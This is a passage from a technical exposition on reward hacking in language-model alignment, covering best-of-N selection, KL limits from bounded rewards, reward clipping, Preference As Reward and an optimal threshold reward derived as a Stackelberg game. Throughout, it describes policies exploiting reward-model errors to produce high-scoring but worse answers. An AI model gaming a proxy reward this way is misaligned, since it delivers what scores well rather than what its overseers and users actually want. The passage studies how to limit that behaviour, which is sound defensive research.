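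Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyse the regret, the gap in average true reward between the best possible policy and the one that selection by the proxy produces. For rewards between 0 and R, they show that soft best-of-N has

regret ≤ √ε·(1/√q + 1/√q̂) + R·√(2·log(1 + (1/q̂ − 1)/N)) + β·log(1/q)

Here q is the base policy's chance of giving a response with the highest true reward, and q̂ is its chance of giving one with the highest proxy reward. The error ε is an average of the proxy's squared error over base-policy responses that gives large errors extra weight. As β falls towards zero, ε approaches the largest squared error on any response, which is the value that applies to best-of-N. Smoothing reduces ε and adds the last term, so it gives a better bound when the proxy is usually accurate but badly wrong on a few responses. (Their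 β is the inverse of the one used here.)

A smaller upper bound on the damage does not prove that the damage is smaller, and these bounds are loose. If q and q̂ are both one in a thousand and R = 1, the bound is below 1, the largest regret possible, only if √ε is less than 0.016. The bound also falls as N grows, so it cannot explain the decline in the table. The experiment provides more direct evidence. Aminian and colleagues sampled from a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with another language model as the judge. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large N, and smoothing reduced the decline.

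How serious this weakness is depends on what the provider measures. Huang and colleagues argued in 2025 that best-of-N is suboptimal for average true reward, even with a well-chosen N. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that it is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor. They define the proxy's error ε as the share of pairs of base-policy responses that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as under the base policy, so the harm from these errors is at most about N·ε. A larger N raises this limit but also makes it easier to find good responses that the base policy rarely gives, and the best N balances the two effects.

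Sriraman and Block also propose a variant whose risk does not grow with N. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M of them. In the example, with M = 16 and a large N, it returns a good answer 98.4% of the time and the exploit 1.6% of the time. The developer still has to choose M, and too large an M makes the exploit likely again.

The disagreement with Huang and colleagues arises from rare, extreme responses. Best-of-N scores poorly on average reward when a few unlikely responses have very high true reward, but missing those responses barely affects its win rate. Win rate also counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than its rival. It is a reasonable measure for comparing chat responses, but a provider worried about rare, severe failures needs a measure that reflects how severe they are.

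## How a limit on reward size limits change in the model

Best-of-N makes a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, however badly the reward model misjudges it. KL-regularised training has no such limit if rewards can be arbitrarily high. A provider can set one by keeping every delivered reward between 0 and a maximum B, called the reward range. The limit then depends only on the ratio B/β.

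### How far the exact optimum can move

The exponential tilt multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator lies between 1 and e^(B/β), and so does Z, because it is an average of such terms. The factor therefore lies between e^(−B/β) and e^(B/β). With B/β = 2, no response can become more than 7.4 times as common or as rare. The same limit applies to any group of responses, such as all those containing a particular exploit.

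The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor, so it is at most B/β. For small reward ranges there is a much tighter limit, which comes from following the KL divergence as the reward strength t rises from 0 to 1/β. At strength t it equals t·E[r] − log Z, with the average taken over the policy at that strength. The slope of log Z is E[r], and the slope of E[r] is the variance of the reward, so two terms cancel and

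d(KL)/dt = t·Var(r)

A quantity that stays within an interval of length B has a variance of at most B²/4, which it reaches by taking the two end values half the time each. Adding up t·B²/4 from 0 to 1/β gives

KL(π_r‖π_ref) ≤ B²/(8β²)

With B/β = 2, the variance limit is 0.5 nats and the simpler one is 2 nats. The variance limit is smaller whenever B/β is below 8, and it is almost exact for small ranges. The largest KL divergence that any reward in the range can produce is z − 1 − log z, where z = a/(1 − e^(−a)) and a = B/β. At a = 2 this is 0.47 nats, and a provider reaches it by giving the full reward to about 21% of the base policy's responses and nothing to the rest.

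The last column of the table shows how common an exploit could become if the base policy produces it once in a thousand responses.

| B/β (also the simple KL limit) | Largest factor for any response | B²/(8β²) | Largest KL possible | Exploit's share, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.125 | 0.12 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 2 | 1.67 | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 8 | 4.92 | 75% |
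| 16 | 8.9 million | 32 | 12.2 | 99.99% |

This protection disappears quickly as B/β rises. At B/β = 4 the exploit is still only a nuisance, but at 8 it can make up most of the model's responses. The limit also holds back good responses. With B/β = 2, a right answer that the base policy gives 5% of the time cannot rise above 28%. In the political example, rewards of 0 and 3 at β = 1 made the neutral answer 69% likely, and no other reward with a range of 3 could have made it more likely.

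### Why there has to be a floor

Only differences between rewards matter under the shift rule, so a ceiling without a floor doesn't limit how much the model can change. Suppose a provider caps rewards at 2 and sets no floor. If 99.9% of the base policy's responses score −5 and the rest are an exploit that scores 2, the gap is 7, and at β = 1 the exploit rises from 0.1% to 52% of responses. Raising every negative score to 0 shrinks the gap to 2, and the exploit then rises only to 0.7%.

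This mistake is easy to make with real reward models, because comparisons don't fix the zero point of their scores. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues with the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the base policy's average score was −7.74. A cap of 2 on that scale would leave almost 10 points between the average score and the cap.

The log-sigmoid has no floor either, and its KL limit can differ from prompt to prompt. If the reward has both a floor and a ceiling, the limit is the same for every prompt. But a floor can give a poor answer and a disastrous one the same reward, so training then does little to replace disastrous answers with poor ones.

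### Steering one token at a time

A decoder that steers token by token applies a new tilt at every token, and the changes can add up. Wang and colleagues prove that if every token's score lies between 0 and B, and a response has at most T tokens, then

KL ≤ T·B/β

Each token contributes its score divided by β, minus the logarithm of that step's normaliser. The score is at most B and the normaliser is at least 1, so no token contributes more than B/β. (The main text of their paper gives the limit as O(B/β), which treats T as a constant.)

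For a 128-token answer with B/β = 2, the formula gives a limit of 256 nats, 512 times the 0.5-nat limit for a whole-response tilt with the same B/β. The 256-nat limit is too loose to be very useful, because a model that always gives the same response is only 89 nats from the base policy if each token of that response has a base probability of one half.

Some of this looseness comes from the proof. Applying the variance argument to each token gives a bound of 128 × 0.5 = 64 nats, a quarter of the formula's value. The total can come close to this bound, reaching 61 nats if, at every position, the scores give the full reward to tokens holding about a fifth of the base policy's probability and nothing to the others.

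Controlled Decoding can avoid this growth with length if its value estimates are exact. It scores a token by the average reward that the base policy would earn by finishing the text from there. The average score of the next token under the base policy therefore equals the score of the text so far. Because the exponential function is convex, the normaliser is at least the exponential of that average divided by β. Each token therefore adds at most the change in score, divided by β, to the log ratio of the new policy's probability to the base policy's. Over the whole response, the changes in score add up to the final reward minus the base policy's average reward, which is at most B, so the KL divergence is at most B/β at any length.

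In practice a neural network estimates these values, and its errors can accumulate from token to token. ARGS has no such cancellation even in theory, because it scores unfinished text as if it were complete, and those scores can jump at any token. In Wang and colleagues' main experiments with ARGS, the reward strength was 0.5 and B was as high as 15, so the formula's limit for 128 tokens is as high as 960 nats. A provider who steers with ARGS has to test whether a limit on reward size helps.

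### A cap during decoding

Wang and colleagues ran such an experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B and greedy ARGS decoding. They generated answers to 1,000 prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants, at reward strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0. Some runs used the reward model's raw score, and others capped it at 5 or 2. For 300 of the prompts, GPT-4 compared the steered answer with an unsteered one.

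At a strength of 0.5, even uncapped steering showed no reward hacking. At higher strengths, the uncapped reward kept rising while the share of steered answers that won or tied against unsteered answers fell below 40%, meaning that more than 60% were worse. Both caps lowered the average reward and raised the win-or-tie rate at the higher strengths. With the cap of 2, reward hacking did not appear at any strength tested.

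The proof of the KL limit does not cover this experiment, although Wang and colleagues say the result agrees with the limit. The experiment capped rewards but set no minimum. It also used greedy decoding, which always takes the top candidate, whereas the proof assumes that the decoder samples from the tilted distribution. Even when all rewards are 0 and the formula gives a KL divergence of 0, a greedy decoder differs from the base policy because it gives only one answer.

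A more direct argument fits greedy decoding better. If the rewards of the candidates differ by at most R, the token ARGS picks has at least e^(−R/β) times the base probability of the most likely token. With R/β = 2, that factor is 14%, so the decoder cannot pick a token that is very unlikely under the base policy. When every candidate scores above the cap, they all tie and the decoder picks the base policy's most likely token. The base policy's complete answers to these prompts scored 2.76 on average, so a cap of 2 probably removed the steering from much of the text that already scored well.

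### What a hard cap costs

Reward clipping limits scores to between −c and c. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traces it to a 2015 system that learned to play video games, and tests it on the 7-billion-parameter chat model Vicuna. Chen and colleagues compared models whose answers had similar average lengths, because their reward model favoured long answers. With proximal policy optimisation, they tried c = 2, c = 4 and no clipping, and a well-chosen c gave better answers at lengths close to the starting model's. With another algorithm, c = 1 was tight enough to hinder learning. They concluded that clipping needs careful tuning.

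The zero point of reward scores is arbitrary, so a fixed clipping range can miss most of them. If most responses score around −8, clipping to between −2 and 2 gives nearly all of them −2, and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Centring the scores before clipping would avoid this.

Even a well-placed cap gives good and excellent answers the same reward. Suppose the base policy gives a mediocre answer 60% of the time, a good one 35% and an excellent one 5%. Their scores before the cap are 1, 4 and 6, and β = 1.

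| Reward | Mediocre | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 4% | 47% | 49% |
| Capped at 4 | 7% | 81% | 12% |

Under the cap, the good answer stays seven times as common as the excellent one, as in the base policy. The provider wants this if the score of 6 is a reward-model error, but not if the score is accurate, and the cap has the same effect in both cases.

Wang and colleagues used questions from Reddit to measure how much a reward cap lowers the average score. With Controlled Decoding, the average was 2.95 for the base policy, 3.10 for uncapped steering and 2.96 with a cap, so the cap removed almost all of the gain. A smoother reward, shaped to make the best use of its range, reached 3.37. With ARGS, however, the average was 3.29 with the cap and 3.26 without it, so the cap did not lower the score. The reward limit in this setting appears to have been 10, more than three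 times the average score, so it should have affected few answers. Part of the drop under Controlled Decoding may therefore be variation between training runs.

### Preference As Reward

A reward can also level off gradually, so that better answers always earn more. Fu and colleagues recommend this on the basis of two design principles: a reward should be bounded, and it should grow quickly at first and then converge slowly to its maximum. Their method, Preference As Reward, applies the sigmoid to the difference between a response's score s and the scores of M reference responses from the starting model:

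r(x,y) = average over the M references of σ(s(x,y) − s_ref)

This reward is the two-sided sigmoid compared earlier with the log-sigmoid on benchmarks. It averages the reward model's predicted chances that the response beats each reference, so it lies between 0 and 1. If each predicted chance were replaced with 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, the average would estimate the response's quantile. Unlike the quantile, the two-sided sigmoid gives nearly equal rewards to responses that the reward model scores nearly equally.

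The slope of the sigmoid is 0.25 when a response scores the same as the reference, which is about where training begins. Six points higher, the slope is about 0.0025. Fu and colleagues found that with the raw score and several of its variants, the win rate began to fall once the proxy score reached about 6. The sigmoid reward is therefore steep while the reward model is useful and nearly flat by the time it stops being useful.

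To test the effect of bounding the reward, they capped the raw score at 5 and, in other runs, raised β from 0.01 to 0.1. Both changes reduced reward hacking, as expected if it depends on the size of reward differences relative to β. To test the effect of the reward's shape, they tried several sigmoid-like curves. Curves centred on the reference did better than uncentred ones, which start at an arbitrary point on the curve. They also tried σ(3(s − s_ref − 3)), which stays low at first and is steepest 3 points above the reference, where the reward model predicts a 95% chance of beating the reference. This reward has the same range as Preference As Reward, but the model trained on it learned more slowly and later showed reward hacking. Limiting the reward's size is therefore not enough, and the provider also has to decide how the reward varies within its range.

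Fu and colleagues compared their method with seven others. Three change the reward model: WARM averages the weights of five reward models, *ODIN* separates quality from length, and a third method penalises large scores during reward model training. The other four transform the score. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates against the starting model, both after one pass through the training data and at the checkpoint that did best on a separate test set.

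| Method | After one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Running mean subtracted, divided by standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| Preference As Reward | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| WARM | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| *ODIN* | 0.0% | 69.0% |
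| Penalty on large scores | 0.0% | 69.4% |

Clipping failed completely, although it limits the reward on both sides at any given moment. It probably failed because its ceiling rises with the running mean as the model learns to score higher. Preference As Reward compares every response with the unchanging starting model, so its ceiling is fixed. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum is a linear change, which by the scale rule has the same effect as a higher β. Rescaling remained stable for one pass of training, but when Fu and colleagues trained for two, it and WARM deteriorated, while Preference As Reward did not.

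The right-hand column shows that at their best checkpoints all the methods are about equally good, and the raw score is as good as any. Preference As Reward does better after the full pass than at its "best" checkpoint, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise. Preference As Reward doesn't produce a better model, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge, but it gives the provider a longer period in which to stop training safely. That longer period is much more valuable to a provider without a trustworthy judge of when quality has peaked than to one who has such a judge and checks often.

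The KL limits cannot explain this robustness. These experiments use a β of 0.005, so B/β is 200 and the KL divergence can exceed 190 nats. In the earlier example of poor answers, good answers and high-scoring nonsense, the exact optimum under Preference As Reward at this β would produce nonsense almost every time. The method probably works because the small slope at high scores makes the model move towards exploits slowly, and training ends before it reaches them. Fu and colleagues say that reward hacking is unavoidable if training goes on long enough.

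They attribute the robustness instead to the critic, which learns more steadily when rewards are bounded. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they prove that the variance of the total reward from any point onwards is at most 1/(1−γ)², where γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards. But they trained with γ = 1, which makes this bound infinite. A simpler reason follows from the inequality behind the KL limit, which shows that a reward between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, though the KL penalty adds variance of its own.

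They also prove that the sigmoid gives the least noisy training signal of any reward with the same average for each response. This shows that it is better to reward a predicted 70% chance of winning with 0.7 than with a random 1 or 0. It does not show that the sigmoid is better than other bounded curves, because the theorem only compares rewards with the same average.

An experiment with GRPO, which has no critic, gives the explanation some support. Fu and colleagues saw no reward hacking there even with the raw score, and Preference As Reward was only slightly better late in training. But GRPO also limits rewards by standardising them within each group. In the groups of five responses used here, a standardised reward can never exceed 2, however high the raw score. The missing critic and this limit could each explain the lack of reward hacking, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

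## The best reward a provider can choose under a fixed limit

A reward range limits how far the model can move, but many rewards fit inside the same range, and they gave different results in the sigmoid experiments. Wang and colleagues work out which one is best for a provider who wants the highest average utility. This reward function gives the full reward B to every response with utility above a cut-off and 0 to every response below it. The cut-off varies by prompt and always equals the resulting model's average utility on that prompt.

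### The provider moves first

The Stackelberg game, in which the provider leads and the model follows, is named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who published his theory of markets in 1934. In a typical economic version, one firm sets its output before a rival does. The first firm can work out how the rival would respond to each possible output, then choose the output that gives it the best result after that response.

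For each prompt, the reward provider's problem is to

maximise U(r) = E[u(x,y)], with y drawn from the tilt π_r

subject to 0 ≤ r(x,y) ≤ B for every response y

The delivered reward affects U only through the model's reply. The KL penalty is in the model's objective but not the provider's, so only the bound B stops the provider from pushing the model arbitrarily far.

The provider benefits from moving first because it can compare how the model would respond to different rewards. In the political example, it would find that rewards of 0 and 3 beat the raw scores. If the provider and the model moved at the same time, any reward paired with its own tilt would be an equilibrium, because every reward gives the provider the same utility when the model's distribution is fixed.

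Other alignment research uses the same name for different games. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, the leader and the follower are both policies. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) studies a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 method with the same order of moves as theirs, but it needs second derivatives of the policy, which are impractical to compute for a language model. Their own method doesn't need these derivatives because the follower's reply has an exact formula.

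### How one response's reward changes the average

Suppose the provider slightly raises the reward of a single response y. That response becomes more likely, and all the others lose probability in proportion to what they had. In symbols,

∂π_r(y′|x)/∂r(x,y) = (1/β)·π_r(y′|x)·(1[y′ = y] − π_r(y|x))

where 1[y′ = y] is 1 if the two responses are the same and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by u(x,y′) and adding up over all responses y′ gives the effect on average utility:

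∂U/∂r(x,y) = (1/β)·π_r(y|x)·(u(x,y) − U(r))

Whether rewarding a response helps or does harm depends only on whether the response is better than the model's current average. Rewarding a mediocre response therefore helps while the model is poor and does harm once the model has improved. The size of the effect also depends on how often the model gives the response, so a small reward for an excellent but very rare response achieves little.

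At the best reward, no small change within the limits can raise U. Wang and colleagues use this to prove their theorem. Each response must satisfy one of these conditions:

- its reward is B, and its utility is at least U;
- its reward is 0, and its utility is at most U;
- its reward is somewhere in between, and its utility is exactly U.

A response with utility above U must therefore get B, and one with utility below U must get 0. This is a threshold reward whose cut-off m* equals U. A response exactly at the cut-off can get any reward from 0 to B, because making a response with average utility more common does not change the average.

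These conditions are circular as a method for choosing rewards. The provider needs the cut-off to know which responses to reward, but the cut-off is the average utility that those rewards produce.

### A direct proof, and why there is only one cut-off

A second proof avoids derivatives and also shows how to find the cut-off. Write w(y) for exp(r(x,y)/β), the factor by which the reward multiplies a response's probability before normalisation. As r runs from 0 to B, w runs from 1 to k = exp(B/β). The provider's problem is then to choose weights between 1 and k that maximise

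U = Σ π_ref·w·u / Σ π_ref·w

Pick any number m and ask whether some choice of weights gives an average utility above it. Because the denominator is positive, U is above m exactly when Σ π_ref·w·(u − m) is positive. The weights enter this sum separately, so each one can be set without regard to the others. To make the sum as large as possible, the provider sets w = k wherever u is above m and w = 1 wherever u is below it. Call the result F(m):

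F(m) = k·Σ π_ref·(u − m), over responses with u ≥ m, + Σ π_ref·(u − m), over responses with u < m

If F(m) is positive, the provider can achieve a utility higher than m, and if it is negative, the provider cannot achieve even m. The best achievable utility is therefore the value m* at which F(m*) = 0, and the weights that achieve it are k where utility is above m* and 1 where it is below. This proves the theorem and shows that the cut-off equals the achieved utility.

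F has exactly one root. As m increases, each response's term falls at a constant rate on each side of that response's utility, k times as fast below it as above it. The term is zero when m equals the utility, so there is no jump. F is therefore continuous and strictly decreasing, and it goes from positive when m is below every utility to negative when m is above every utility. A provider can find the root by bisection.

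F(m) = 0 when k times the average amount by which the utility of the base policy's responses exceeds m equals the average amount by which it falls short. Both averages are taken over all responses, so a response below m counts as zero excess and one above m counts as zero shortfall. Statisticians call this cut-off an expectile of the utility distribution. It equals the mean when k = 1 and approaches the highest available utility as k grows.

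If the provider adds 10 to every utility, or doubles them all, the cut-off moves with them and the delivered reward stays the same. The arbitrary zero point of reward-model scores, which can ruin a fixed cap, therefore doesn't affect the threshold reward. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities still matter, so the threshold reward uses more information than a reward based on rank alone.

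Statisticians had solved closely related problems before anyone applied them to language models. Sometimes they know only that the correct weights for their data lie between two bounds, and they want the most extreme weighted average those bounds allow. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* (2018) and *Generalizing Off-Policy Learning under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) both sort the outcomes and find where the weights switch from one bound to the other. *Quantifying Differential Privacy under Temporal Correlations* (2016) has variables between 1 and an exponential, as here, and uses Dinkelbach's theorem, which states that m is the maximum of Q/D, with D positive, exactly when the maximum of Q − m·D is zero. This is the step from U to F above. In the two policy-learning papers, the bounds reflect uncertainty about the weights, whereas a reward provider can choose the weights.

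### An example with five responses

Suppose the base policy can give five responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.18, 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20 and utilities of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Its average utility is 1.52. With B/β = 2, k is about 7.39. If the top two responses get the full reward, the average utility is

(7.39 × 0.62 + 0.90) / (7.39 × 0.20 + 0.80) = 2.41

where 0.62 and 0.90 are the contributions of the top two and bottom three responses to the base policy's average. The same calculation for the other possible groups gives this table.

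| Responses that get the full reward | Average utility |
|---|---|
| None | 1.52 |
| Top one | 1.80 |
| Top two | 2.41 |
| Top three | 2.22 |
| Top four | 1.84 |
| All five | 1.52 |

The best choice is to reward the top two responses. A provider with a short list can find the group by hand, working down from the top and adding each response whose utility exceeds the average achieved so far. Rewarding only the first response gives an average of 1.80, so the second response, with a utility of 3, joins the group. This raises the average to about 2.41, which is the cut-off. The third response has a utility of only 2, so the provider stops.

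The next table shows the results for each response. Its slopes are the change in average utility per β of extra reward, first when no response has a reward and then at the optimum.

| Utility | Base probability | Slope before any reward | Best reward | Final probability | Slope at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | B | 0.065 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | B | 0.584 | 0.35 |
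| 2 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.132 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.132 | −0.19 |
| 0 | 0.20 | −0.30 | 0 | 0.088 | −0.21 |

At first, the third response has a larger positive slope than the best response because it is common and better than average. Once the top two responses have their full reward, the average is above 2, so any reward for the third response would lower it. Each column of slopes adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because raising every reward by the same amount leaves the average unchanged.

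Wang and colleagues give their own five-response example, also with B/β = 2, in which the provider should reward more than just the favourite response. A slightly smoothed threshold reward gives an average utility of 1.39, compared with 1.06 for rewarding only the favourite. The favourite is so rare under the base policy that even the full reward cannot make it common, and rewarding it alone misses the chance to promote other good responses.

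How many responses deserve a reward depends on the limit. The table uses the same five responses and changes only B/β.

| B/β | Responses that get the full reward | Average utility, which is also the cut-off | Their combined share of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Top three | 1.95 | 73% |
| 2 | Top two | 2.41 | 65% |
| 4 | Top two | 2.97 | 93% |
| 6 | Top one | 3.73 | 89% |

With a very small limit, the cut-off is close to the base policy's average utility, so the provider rewards every response that is better than average. As the limit rises, the cut-off rises too, and the provider rewards fewer responses. The third response loses its reward when B/β reaches about 1.16, and the second at about 4.32. Whether a response gets a reward therefore depends on the limit and on the other possible responses to the prompt, as well as on its own quality. An answer with a utility of 2 might earn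 the full reward on a hard prompt, where most answers are worse, and nothing on an easy one.

The cut-off m* always lies between the worst and best utilities, so if answers are simply right or wrong, it separates the two groups, however rare the right ones are. This is an advantage over a reference chosen at a fixed percentile, which can itself be a wrong answer when right ones are rare.

### The distribution that results

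The optimised model's distribution is proportional to k·π_ref above the cut-off and to π_ref below it. In the example, the odds of getting one of the top two responses rise by the full factor of 7.39, from 1:4 to about 1.85:1. Relative probabilities within each group stay the same, so the best response is still a ninth as common as the second-best.

The provider does best by rewarding the top two responses equally, even though it knows that the best is worth 4 and the second is worth 3. The best response already has the maximum reward, so the provider can favour it only by reducing the reward for the second. That would shift probability from the second response to all four others, most of which are worse. Based on the slopes in the table, a cut of 0.1β would lower the average utility by about 0.035.

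By the inversion formula, the theorem's target has the highest average utility of all the targets a provider can reach with a reward range of B. But its KL divergence from the base policy in the example is 0.47 nats, almost exactly the most that any reward in that range can produce.

Keeping the base proportions also keeps some of the base policy's biases. Suppose the model in the political example gives a useless answer (utility 0) 50% of the time, a left-leaning answer (utility 1) 45% of the time and a neutral answer (utility 2) 5% of the time. With B/β = 1, the cut-off is 0.80, so the left-leaning and neutral answers both get the full reward. The model gives fewer useless answers, but the left-leaning answer remains nine times as common as the neutral one. With B/β = 3, the cut-off rises to 1.26, so only the neutral answer gets a reward, and its share rises to 51%. The threshold reward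 corrects a bias only when the cut-off falls between the utilities of the answer the base policy favours and the answer the user prefers.

The theorem maximises an average, and the result is whatever distribution achieves the maximum. *Inference Time Alignment*, a plain-language account on the first author's website, describes the aim as bringing the model's reply closer to the user's desired distribution, which the theorem doesn't quite do. The inversion formula is the right tool for a provider that wants a particular mix of answers, such as an even split between two good ones.

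### The likeness to a capped contract

Economists study a similar problem in contract design. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the classic version, which dates from 1979 and 1983. A principal wants an agent to work hard but can't observe the effort, so the principal commits to a payment for each possible outcome. The agent then chooses the action that maximises expected payment minus the cost of effort. Under limited liability, the payments can't be negative.

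Wang and colleagues map their game onto this model. The provider is the principal, the language model is the agent, the response is the outcome and the reward is the payment. The KL penalty corresponds to the cost of effort, and the reward's limits of 0 and B correspond to a floor and a cap on payments.

The most important difference is that payments cost the principal money, while a delivered reward costs the provider nothing. This is why the best reward is all or nothing. If the provider had to pay for each reward out of its own utility, it would maximise the average of u − r. Setting the slope of that average to zero gives, for responses whose reward is strictly between 0 and B,

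r(x,y) = u(x,y) − c

where c is β plus the average of u − r under the optimised model. Responses for which this is negative get 0, and those for which it exceeds B get B. With β = 1 and B = 2, the five responses would get about 1.43, 0.43, 0, 0 and 0. The average utility would be 1.78, at a cost of 0.20. Paying for the threshold reward would cost 1.30 on average and leave only 1.11, less than the 1.52 that the provider gets for free from the base policy. A paying principal would therefore reward the best response more than the second-best, and a provider with free rewards has no reason to.

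A cap on payments can also substantially reduce what a principal earns. *Are Bounded Contracts Learnable and Approximately Optimal?* (2024) constructs a case where, for a small number ε, the best uncapped contract earns the principal ε·(1 + log(1/ε)), but no capped contract earns more than 3ε. If ε is one in a million, the uncapped contract earns about five times that limit. In the five-response example, a provider could bring the average utility as close to 4 as it liked without a cap, but accepts 2.41 with one in order to limit drift.

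The agents also differ. In the classic model, the agent picks from a set of actions, each with a fixed distribution of outcomes. A language model can choose any distribution over responses, with a penalty set by the KL divergence. Economists have studied this kind of agent too, though Wang and colleagues say that it requires new techniques. *Flexible Moral Hazard Problems with Adverse Selection* (2025) traces the idea of an agent directly choosing the output distribution back to a 1987 paper by Holmström and Milgrom. It also cites two recent studies, by Mattsson and Weibull and by Bonham and Riggs-Cragun, in which the agent incurs a KL penalty for changing that distribution.

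### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the provider's utility u is the right quantity to maximise, but in practice u is a learned score that can be wrong. Suppose the reward model scored the best of the five responses at 40 instead of 4. The calculated cut-off would rise to about 6.5, and the provider would reward only that response. The true average utility would fall from 2.41 to 1.80, even though the reward model had ranked all five responses correctly. Wang and colleagues also assume a benign user, and acknowledge that a reward model trained on malicious preferences could produce a misaligned model.

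The provider also has to know β, since k depends on it, but less precisely than for the inversion formula. In the five-response example, rewarding the top two is best for any B/β from about 1.16 to 4.32. If the optimiser used half the intended β, the provider would still have chosen the right group, and average utility would be 2.97, higher than planned. But the KL divergence would rise from 0.47 to 1.27 nats, so the provider would lose the protection against drift that the limit was meant to give.

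The theorem assumes that training produces the exact tilt, which real methods only approximate. It also applies only to a limit on reward size, so a threshold reward may not be best under other limits, such as a cap on KL divergence.

The published proof also assumes a finite set of responses. This holds in practice, because a model with a finite vocabulary and a length limit has only finitely many responses. The direct proof doesn't need the assumption, as long as the base policy's utility has a finite average. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar threshold result for outcomes in a continuous interval, where the ratio between two distributions has an upper and a lower bound.

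## Estimating the threshold and testing it on language models

The equation F(m) = 0 defines the best cut-off, but F is an average over every response the base policy can give, and nobody can list them all. Wang and colleagues estimate it from a sample. They draw M responses to the prompt from the base policy, score each one with the reward model, and compute

F̂(m) = (1/M)·Σ wᵢ·(uᵢ − m)

where uᵢ is the score of the i-th response, and wᵢ is k = exp(B/β) if that score is at least m and 1 if it is lower. They then find the root by bisection. F̂ can't be negative at the lowest score in the sample or positive at the highest, so the root lies between the two. The algorithm tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the sign changes, and repeats. Twenty rounds narrow the interval by a factor of about a million.

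In the five-response example, k is 7.39 and the true cut-off is 2.41. A typical sample of ten might contain two answers worth 3, three worth 2, three worth 1 and two worth 0. F̂(2) is then 0.78 and F̂(3) is −1.5, and bisection ends at 2.34. The provider therefore rewards answers worth 3 or more, as it would if it used the true cut-off.

F̂ is correct on average at any fixed m, but ten samples can still give the wrong cut-off. The best answer has a base probability of 2%, so it appears in only 18% of sets of ten. Across many such sets, the estimated cut-off selects the right two answers about three times in four. When it fails, it is usually below 2, so the third answer also gets the reward and the average utility drops from 2.41 to 2.22.

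### Softening the step

With a hard threshold, a small error in a score near the cut-off changes the reward by the full amount B, and all the responses on one side of the cut-off get exactly the same reward. Wang and colleagues replace the step with a curve:

r(x,y) = B·σ(α·(u(x,y) − m̂(x)))

Here m̂ is the estimated cut-off, and α, the shaping strength, sets how sharply the reward rises. The reward's slope at the cut-off is αB/4. As α goes to 0, every response's reward tends to B/2, and by the shift rule a constant reward leaves the base policy unchanged. As α goes to infinity, the curve becomes the hard threshold, with a reward of B/2 exactly at the cut-off. They prove that the average utility under the exact tilt changes continuously with α, tending to the base policy's average as α goes to 0 and to the best achievable average as α goes to infinity.

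The table shows how much utility the softening loses in the five-response example, with B = 2 and β = 1. It includes a reward equal to half the utility, which also runs from 0 to 2.

| Reward | Average utility |
|---|---|
| None (α near 0) | 1.52 |
| Soft threshold, α = 1 | 1.97 |
| Half the utility | 2.08 |
| Soft threshold, α = 2 | 2.18 |
| Soft threshold, α = 3 | 2.27 |
| Hard threshold | 2.41 |

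At α = 1, the soft threshold does worse than the straight line because its rewards run only from 0.17 to 1.66, which leaves a quarter of the range unused. A suitable α also depends on the reward model, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling α.

Wang and colleagues conclude that if the utility lies between 0 and B, some α always does at least as well as using the utility unchanged as the reward, except when every answer is worth either 0 or B. In that case, the utility is already the best possible reward, and any softening shrinks the gap between good and bad answers.

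### Shaping a learned value function

Controlled Decoding scores tokens with a value function, a learned estimate of the average final reward. Wang and colleagues keep the decoding rule and change the training data. For each of 10,000 prompts, they sample ten complete responses, estimate the cut-off and replace the raw scores with shaped rewards, then train the value function as usual. This adds nothing to decoding time, but the method does not compute a cut-off for new prompts, so the value function has to generalise from its training prompts to what counts as a good answer there.

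Even a perfect value function would not produce the exact tilt. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* that the decoding rule is optimal for an objective that trades value against KL divergence one token at a time. They note that this objective is more restrictive than the one for whole responses.

For the threshold reward, let q be the chance that the base policy will finish a partial response above the cut-off. The value is B·q, so Controlled Decoding multiplies the token's probability by exp(Bq/β), or k^q, before normalising. The exact tilt multiplies it by the average of exp(r/β) over the possible endings, which is 1 + (k − 1)·q. The two factors agree when q is 0 or 1, but with B/β = 4 and q = 0.1, the exact factor is 6.4 and Controlled Decoding uses 1.5. Controlled Decoding therefore gives too little weight to tokens that offer a small chance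 of a good answer, which include most useful early tokens when good answers are rare.

### Shaping the scores of candidate tokens

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) scores candidate tokens with the reward model itself, so it doesn't need to train a value function. The shaped version takes the ten most likely tokens as its sample and solves for a new cut-off at every position. These tokens are not random draws, so it weights each term in F̂ by the token's base probability instead of by 1/M.

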